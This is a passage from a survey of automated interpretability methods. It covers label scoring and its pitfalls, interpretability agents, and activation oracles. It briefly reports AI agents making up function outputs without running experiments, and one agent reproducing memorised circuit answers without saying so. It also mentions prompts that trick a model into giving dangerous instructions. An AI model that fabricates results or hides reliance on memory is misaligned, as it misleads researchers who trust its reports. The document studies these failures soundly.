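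Harder tests don't help if it's unclear what a label covers. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the 2023 labels. A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food or only toppings. Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in a formal language with fixed meanings, such as a programming language. The structured labels of *Semantic Regexes* are a step in that direction.

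### Clues in the test items

A label score is informative only if the scorer needs the label to do well. Chen (2026) checked this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* with simple rules that used only details of how the test was built, such as the number and position of the marks, and not the label or the words of the passages.

Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small. In activating passages, the code marked every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In the other passages, it marked a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so the non-activating passages had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Chen's rule answered no if a passage had that fixed number of marks, and yes otherwise. Over 1,001 runs, its balanced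 accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

Chen had given the rule the fixed number. A version without that number answered no to the passages with the most marks in each run, and scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a much smaller set of runs for Gemma 2 2B, this version's advantage was too uncertain to count.

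Other test sets contain different clues. When Chen rebuilt items with the current version of Delphi, the code always marked the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule that used only that position scored 0.978. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long and usually have the strongest activation in the middle. Predicting an activation there and zero everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. OpenAI's 2023 data lists the five strongest passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those passages and 0 for the rest gave a correlation of 0.23, while GPT-4, which was given the labels but not this ordering, reached 0.16.

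To test whether language models used the clues, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that both groups of passages had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, as expected, but Llama 3.1 70B's score of 0.861 changed by only 0.001. A published difference between two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B also remained. There is some evidence that another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did use the clues, since it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. The clues make a score of 0.84 hard to interpret, but Chen did not find that they had reversed any published ranking.

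Clues are a bigger problem when researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages without any labels, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels.

Chen's remedy is to compare the scorer with the best rule that ignores the label, and to repeat the test with a label taken from another feature. If $S_G$ is the best rule's score, $e$ the real label and $\tilde e$ the wrong one, a score counts as evidence about the label only if

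$$\text{score}(e) > S_G \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S_G.$$

Chen cut new passages at random positions, so that the token with the strongest activation could appear anywhere in them, and ran the wrong-label control on 49 features. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers, had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the labels. The control requires only one more run of the scorer, so there is little reason to leave it out.

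### Scores that change from run to run

Even a scorer that uses the label may give a feature a different score when an arbitrary part of the pipeline changes. van der Ben and colleagues measured this for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation,

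$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the numerator is the variance between different features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score across conditions. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the scores hardly reflect lasting differences between features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero.

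| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the first value is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. Most scores were stable when the label was paraphrased, but the fuzzing score was not, which suggests that it depends on the label's wording as well as its meaning. No score was reliable when the researchers drew new examples.

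Together, these pipeline choices explained more of the variance than the type of SAE did, for every score and both models. The type of SAE explained the most variance for detection on Apertus-8B, at 11%, while the collection of texts explained 50%. A comparison of two kinds of SAE that uses one collection of texts and one random draw therefore can't show whether a small difference comes from the SAEs.

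Some of the instability is legitimate, since a feature for legal language should behave differently on computer code. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, two general collections made largely of web text. Small tests probably contributed. The detection test used ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature, a tenth of what EleutherAI's researchers used, so a couple of odd passages could change a feature's score substantially. Averages over many features were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections of texts.

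van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation over several draws before interpreting it. They set two minimum conditions: an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5, and an overlap between the top-ranked features of different runs that is at least twice what chance would give. Comparing the labels themselves is no substitute, because labels from different runs had similar meanings even when their scores differed widely.

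### Scores without a label

A label may score low either because the explainer wrote a bad label or because the unit has no clear meaning. Researchers who only want to compare units or networks can avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label. For image models, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which automates a task that earlier researchers had given to people. The participant sees one group of images that strongly activate a unit and another group that activate it weakly, then has to pick which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates the unit more.

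The automated version uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, to compare each new image with both groups. A simple classifier turns the similarities into a probability for each answer. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the correct answer on the $i$th of $N$ such tasks for the unit, the score is

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

The score reproduced the human ranking of nine models from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Zimmermann and colleagues then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that the same evaluation with human participants would have cost about a billion dollars. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were less interpretable. When a ResNet-50 was trained, the score rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell steadily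 as accuracy improved.

Human tests have not confirmed this trade-off for newer models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people who predicted where features of six vision transformers would fire or described what the features represented. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark. Six models are too few to rule out a weak trend, and the units were SAE features, so both findings could be right. The automated score could also underrate a unit for an abstract idea, such as danger, which people might understand even though the images that activate it look nothing alike.

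For language models, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses an intruder test. The evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. On 105 features, people succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One in seven features scored below 30%. The test is a good way to compare SAEs, but it doesn't evaluate labels, so anyone who intends to use a label still has to test it.

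### Causal scores

All of these scores measure how well a label predicts when a unit fires. A researcher who wants to edit a model or change its behaviour needs to know how the unit affects the output, and a label that predicts activations may not help with that. In the replacement tests by Huang and colleagues, neurons chosen by their labels affected the answers about as much as random neurons on most tasks, while neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs had a much larger effect. The labels therefore failed to identify neurons that mattered for these tasks.

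Causal scores test a label against the effect of changing the unit. For intervention scoring, EleutherAI's researchers have the target write text normally and then with the feature amplified. They measure how much more probable the label becomes, according to the scorer, when it reads the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

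Amplifying almost any feature enough makes the model repeat a few words, and that effect is easy to label. The researchers therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, with a separate label written for each score.

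Puri and colleagues use a simpler causal score, faithfulness. They multiply the feature's activation by various factors and record the share of outputs that express the label. With $R_{\max}$ as the highest share and $R_0$ as the share when the feature is off, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If 10% of outputs mention the concept with the feature off and 55% do at the best setting, the score is 0.5. The formula uses the best setting, so a label may score well at a strength the feature never reaches in normal use.

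If a label outscores a wrong label, still scores well against hard negatives and keeps its score over new draws, it lets a reader predict which texts of the tested kind will activate the feature. If it also has a good causal score, the reader can predict what amplifying the feature will do. Neither result proves that the feature reflects something the target learned. Chen cites two 2026 studies in which SAEs trained on random transformers, or with random feature directions, scored close to ordinary ones. EleutherAI's researchers had found a much larger gap. Their randomly initialised SAE had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, and the trained one 0.76. How impressive a label score looks therefore depends partly on which random network researchers compare it with.

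## Agents that run experiments on a network

An agent is a language model that tests and revises its explanation of a unit in a loop. It proposes a hypothesis, writes inputs that should separate the hypothesis from its alternatives, runs the target model on them, and revises the hypothesis to fit the results. This can catch errors that a one-shot labeller has no way to test for, such as labelling a feature "stop" when it fires on the word only after "don't" or "won't". The loop takes many more model calls than a single prompt, and it has not always produced better explanations. Auditing agents use a similar loop to search a whole model for hidden behaviour.

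### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions for testing such agents. The researchers wrote the functions to imitate parts of neural networks, so they know the correct descriptions. An agent can only choose inputs and see the outputs.

Some of the functions imitate a neuron that responds to one concept. To implement them, the researchers told Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if not. The function's output is

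$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ come from the model's scores for the two answers. In one run, the hidden concept was road transport and GPT-4 was the agent. It started with six everyday words, of which only "car" got a high output (0.98). Next it tried some emotions along with "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). Guessing that the concept had to do with transport, it tested "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost 0), then "motorcycle" (0.95), "helicopter" and "submarine" (both almost 0). Its final description was "ground transportation vehicles", which is close, though a little broad given the result for "train".

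To score a description like this one, a second language model reads it and picks which of three words the function responds to. It does so for ten sets of words, and a random guess is right a third of the time. Other functions map a country to its capital or a gemstone to its colour, and for these the model picks among input–output pairs. For numeric functions the agent also writes code. If $f$ is the true function and $g$ the agent's code, the code passes if

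$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

for $x$ between −128 and 128.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which sometimes made up a function's outputs without running it. But GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and the code it wrote passed for only 33% of the numeric functions. Experiments were less useful than good examples for identifying concepts. The agent scored 0.56 using only its own experiments, while GPT-4 scored 0.89 without experiments when given a list of ten words, two of them related to the concept. The agent tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which give no clue to a concept such as arachnids. An agent that started from the list also scored 0.89, so experiments did not improve the score. For relations such as country to capital, experiments raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

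The agents usually described the overall behaviour correctly but missed local details. The researchers had corrupted some functions on part of their domain, for instance by making one return "undefined" for every country in South America. In numeric functions the corrupted interval could be only 5 to 20 units long, so an agent testing every 25 units could miss it.

Sometimes the agent had the right data and misread it. One function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 at around $x = 6$. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. By the formula above, its code has an error of only about 0.04, so it would pass. The scoring can therefore also miss local errors. In the corrupted relations, only two of the ten test items come from the corrupted part, so a description that leaves out the exception can still do well on the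 other eight.

### Experiments on images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built to study image models. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, and writes Python programs that call a set of tools. One tool finds the 15 images in a standard dataset that activate a neuron most strongly. Others generate an image from a description or edit an existing one. If the dataset images suggest that a neuron responds to bowties, MAIA can generate an image of a pet in a bowtie and another of a child in one, or replace the bowtie in a photograph with a plain shirt, and compare the activations. To limit confirmation bias, the researchers added a tool that asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe what a group of images has in common.

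MAIA was tested on 85 synthetic neurons built from an object detector. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog on a leash. Human judges saw the correct label and chose which of two descriptions fitted it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an older one-shot labeller, 73% of the time. Human experts also described a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA, and the judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to theirs 53% of the time.

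A second test measured classification accuracy instead of relying on anyone's judgment of a text. It used a network that classified four breeds of dog and had learned to rely on the background, because each breed usually appeared in the same type of scenery. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the dog itself. On test images with the backgrounds switched, a classifier built on those 22 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for a classifier built on 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had access to balanced training data, which MAIA did not have.

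Some of MAIA's mistakes came from its image generator, which did not always follow the prompt. Others came from the agent itself, which people still had to check for confirmation bias and for conclusions based on too few images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) updates the design with an agent that can reuse variables from earlier experiments and run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA to name visual concepts, with a limit of 25 rounds.

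### Agents that label features

SAGE (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that applies the loop to SAE features in language models. GPT-5 reads ten strongly activating texts and writes four candidate explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, checks the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Qwen3-4B as negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't".

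Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on 12 layers from three models, using ten features per layer. Averaged over the layers, 59% of new texts written from SAGE's labels activated the feature, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. The accuracy of predicting activations on existing texts improved less, from 0.64 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.71 with SAGE's. The larger gain is on the task that SAGE repeats during its loop, and 120 features is a small sample, but examples like "can't" show the kind of error that a one-shot labeller cannot correct.

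The evidence that another agent improves labels is weaker than it looks. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise a one-shot label up to four times, then ranked all the versions on seven scores. A revised label came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revised labels and one original, a revised one would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, a revised label came first for only 64% of features, which suggests that its revisions were on average worse than the original.

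Unlike the labellers, their system can also find features. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the agent looks for ones that are much more active on Spanish prompts than on others.

### Agents that explain circuits

A circuit is a group of components in a model that together carry out one task. The components are usually MLPs and attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent can look up which tokens a head attends to and translate a component's output into words. It can also test a component's causal effect with activation patching, which replaces the component's output with its value from a different prompt to see how the prediction changes. On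 average, the agent made 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the components by function.

GPT-5 judged the explanations by matching each one to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a one-shot version of Claude that received the results of a fixed set of experiments. The test was also lenient, because each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from, and with two, a random match is right half the time.

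A fixed procedure can be enough for some circuits. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini label the features that were active on a prompt and group them by meaning, without running any experiments. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the target model has to identify "Texas" before it can answer "Austin". On questions like this, the procedure found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, at about five cents per prompt. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

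### When the agent already knows the answer

Haklay and colleagues doubt that matching the published explanations measures research ability. The best-known of their six circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked about this circuit, Claude listed its heads by layer and number, along with their published functions, without running any experiments. This recall was easy to overlook because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and mostly used its own wording. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit. On another circuit, Claude could guess much of the published mechanism from the task alone.

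To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed noise into the results of its experiments. With $\alpha$ as the share of noise, Claude saw

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}.$$

Accuracy dropped sharply when $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the experiments. Accuracy hardly changed at lower values, which could be because Claude relied on memory or because it could detect the pattern despite the noise.

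The published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

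Comparing final answers also gives no credit for good experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by running its code as well as reading its conclusions. But its replication tasks use ten well-known circuits, so memory could still help an agent.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid much of the problem by using 84 circuits from small transformers trained to follow known programs. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The programs give the correct role of each of the 163 components, and there is no famous paper about these circuits for an agent to remember. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role, and tests it with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses.

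| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component (five options) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of the component's description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Share of code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Always answering with the most common type would score 0.44, so the results in the first row are weaker than they look. The descriptions, which a researcher would read, are much less reliable. The three stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but failed later, when they designed incomplete tests or wrote code that crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran. Testing still helped these three models, whose scores for describing the whole task fell by 3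 to 14 percentage points without it.

But an agent can get a high score without any testing. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model without a prescribed procedure. It described the whole task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. Yet it intervened on the circuit in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

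Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right because it often mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result suggests that benchmark scores may not carry over to real networks.

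### Swapping components that share a function

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no correct explanation. If two heads really do the same job, then exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has two sets of weights that the researchers can swap separately: the KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it writes to the stream. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

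$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right),$$

where each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the swap. The researchers measured it on 40 examples of each task.

A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

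$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all heads. If $a$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.25, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that heads are on average closer to another group than to their own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-shot (average) | Correlation with published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
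| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The last column gives the rank correlation, across runs, between the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups. It is positive for four of the circuits and about zero for the fifth, the one with the doubtful previous-token head. The score therefore tracks expert opinion to some extent, even though it is computed without it. This is useful because the agent's results vary a lot between runs, and a researcher can keep the run with the most coherent groups. In the acronym circuit, the best run scored 0.30, well above the score of the published groups.

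Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and even the published groups score at most 0.21, so the groups overlap heavily by this measure. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if they do different things. The biggest gap is that the score depends only on how the agent sorts the heads, so an agent that sorted them perfectly but described every group wrongly would score the same as one that described them correctly.

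## Models trained to answer questions about activations

An agent may run the target model dozens of times to test one explanation. Researchers can instead train a language model to read activations and answer a question about a single run from a single prompt. The activations go into the prompt next to the question, much as an image does in a model that accepts images.

Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) tried an early version of this approach in *Meta-Models*. They trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews. Then they asked it whether Llama was lying, which the training had not covered. An explainer trained on sentiment alone was right about 75% of the time, but one trained on sentiment, emotions and language identification was barely better than chance. Each figure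 averages only two runs.

Later that year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt moved to open-ended questions, a task they named LatentQA. Their target had a system prompt, an instruction that sets the assistant's behaviour, such as telling it to act like a pirate. The explainer received activations from the conversation and had to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Most follow-up work kept to one subject, such as the target's beliefs about its user. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained on a wider mix to get an explainer that could also handle questions unlike those in its training.

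### Putting an activation into a prompt

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Training usually leaves the copied weights alone and adjusts only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder token for each activation, and then the question. The first two layers process this prompt normally. At placeholder $i$ the oracle's residual stream now holds a vector $h_i$, and the researchers add the target's activation $v_i$ to it:

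$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The fraction has length 1, so the added vector always has the same length as $h_i$. For example, with the two-entry vectors $h = (6, 8)$ and $v = (0, 300)$, $h$ has length 10, $v$ shrinks to $(0, 10)$, and the sum is $(6, 18)$. This norm matching lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without separate tuning for each. However, it discards the length of $v$, so the oracle receives the same input for a strong activation as for a weak one that points the same way.

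LatentQA overwrote the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew about 100,000-fold during training. Switching to addition fixed the problem.

### Training questions that need no labels

The full training set has about one million examples of three kinds.

| Kind of data | Examples | Typical question | Source of the correct answer |
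|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts (from LatentQA) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Answers written by a language model |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Neighbouring tokens | 600,000 | What are the previous ten tokens? | The text itself |

The third kind is self-supervised. For example, given the target's activation at "sport" in the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of basketball", the oracle may have to produce the words before it, "Michael Jordan plays the", or the words after it, "of basketball". The oracle does not see the sentence, so it has to get the words from the activation. Any text can be used this way because it contains its own answers, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the same project, compares the task to pretraining language models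 on raw text. Training on the whole set took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen and colleagues tested what each kind of data contributes by comparing an untrained model with oracles trained on system prompts only, on system prompts and classification, and on all three kinds. Of twelve pairings of a model with an evaluation task, the full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. It also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. On one task with Gemma-2-9B, the oracle trained only on system prompts scored 91% at its best learning rate but 65% at the second best.

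The full mixture is both larger and more varied than the mixture without token prediction. To separate the effects of size and variety, the researchers used Qwen3-8B to test a version of the full mixture cut to 400,000 examples, the size of the mixture without token prediction. The cut version did better than that mixture on most measures, although it had far fewer question-and-answer examples. The full mixture of a million examples did better still, so both variety and quantity helped, at least on this model.

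In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that the LatentQA questions are a weak part of the mixture. Many concern details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not hold, which could reward guessing. The team instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the average score on AObench, their collection of eleven tests, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance level. Replacing web text with the target's own reasoning in the token-prediction task raised it only to 0.274. All the changes together, including activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection, raised it to 0.435. The team still calls the gains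 in capability marginal, and thinks the oracles improved more at being specific and following instructions.

Bauer and colleagues also suspect that token prediction, which they call past lens and future lens, is not the best first task for training an oracle. An explainer can get better at it by learning surface patterns in text, and they saw training loss fall without a matching improvement on their tests. They expect the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which learn to rebuild an activation from its description, to become a better starting point, with question answering added afterwards, but they did not run the comparison. When they compared ways of inserting the vector into the prompt on Qwen3-8B, every run that overwrote the placeholder, as the autoencoders do, did significantly worse than norm-matched addition, but this does not show which training task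 is better.

Token prediction is still used. It makes up 37.5% of the training data in the recipe that *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies to Qwen3.6-27B. Questions about the user make up another 37.5%, and the remaining tasks are to predict the target's replies and the next steps of its reasoning. The oracle receives activations from every layer of the target, each inserted into the oracle's corresponding layer.

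### A short list of concepts in between

Nothing in an oracle's answer indicates which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a system at the research lab Transluce in which a person can check this. An encoder first reduces each activation $a$ to a short list of concepts:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

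The part in brackets gives a number for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the others to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns what remains back into a vector. A decoder, a copy of the target with an adapter, receives these vectors and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on what is asked.

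The encoder looks like a sparse autoencoder, but Huang and colleagues train it for a different purpose. They cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The target reads the first 32, the encoder compresses the activations of the middle 16, and the decoder has to predict the last 16, called $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\ a'_1,\dots,a'_{16}\big).$$

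The remaining concepts are therefore those that help predict what comes next. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model infers about its user, such as their marital status.

The bottleneck lets a person look up the active concepts, which an automated pipeline has labeled. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. That label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could well be active on harmless requests too. A second example is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and when asked about such errors, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time.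 Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons.

The concepts became easier to label as the training data grew to about 72 million tokens, but improvement then levelled off. Part of the problem was that nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used in the 72-million-token run. Adding a training term that pulls unused concepts towards the current activations kept more than 90% of the concepts in use, but did not remove the plateau. Ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook the method on larger amounts of data.

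The decoder's answers also improved with more data. On gender and age, two user attributes held out from training, it matched a LatentQA decoder without a bottleneck from 36 million tokens onwards. On harder tasks, the bottleneck sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder mentioned the harmful action in prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts mentioned the action half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For a more complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

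Training with the bottleneck seems to help even if researchers remove it later. The resulting decoder has the same architecture and training data as the LatentQA decoder, but it did better across the case studies. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer detail during training.

### Whether a model explains itself best

An oracle is a copy of its target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different model would do as well, using three types of question. For each type, an existing interpretability method supplied the correct answers for training.

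The first type of question is about which inputs activate a feature, and Neuronpedia's labels serve as the answers. The second type is about the effects of activation patching. For example, the experimenter runs the target on "Paris is the capital of" but replaces one activation with its value from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the output changes and to what. The third type is about the effects of changing the input. For example, the target gets a multiple-choice question with "Hint: B" at the end, and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint.

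For the first type the target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores below are out of 100.

| Explainer | Agreement with existing labels | Simulation score, SAE features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
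| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The target explained itself much better than Qwen3-8B did, and on whole activations it also beat a 70B Llama model, almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, did just as well as the target. Performance apparently depends on how similar the two models' activations are, not on whether the explainer and target are the same model. The 70B results support this, since that model improved a great deal when the researchers first trained a linear map from the target's activations to its own.

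On the other two types, with Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainer had to get both parts of the answer right. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 64% of patching questions about itself, while Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 54% of the same questions. On hint questions, the scores were 83% and 58%. The hint task puts no activation in the prompt, so a shared format for vectors can't directly explain that gap. A copy of the target has another advantage there, since it can process the same question with nearly the same weights and reach the target's answer. Having the right weights was not enough, though, as Qwen3-8B scored only 5% on patching and 9% on hints without training.

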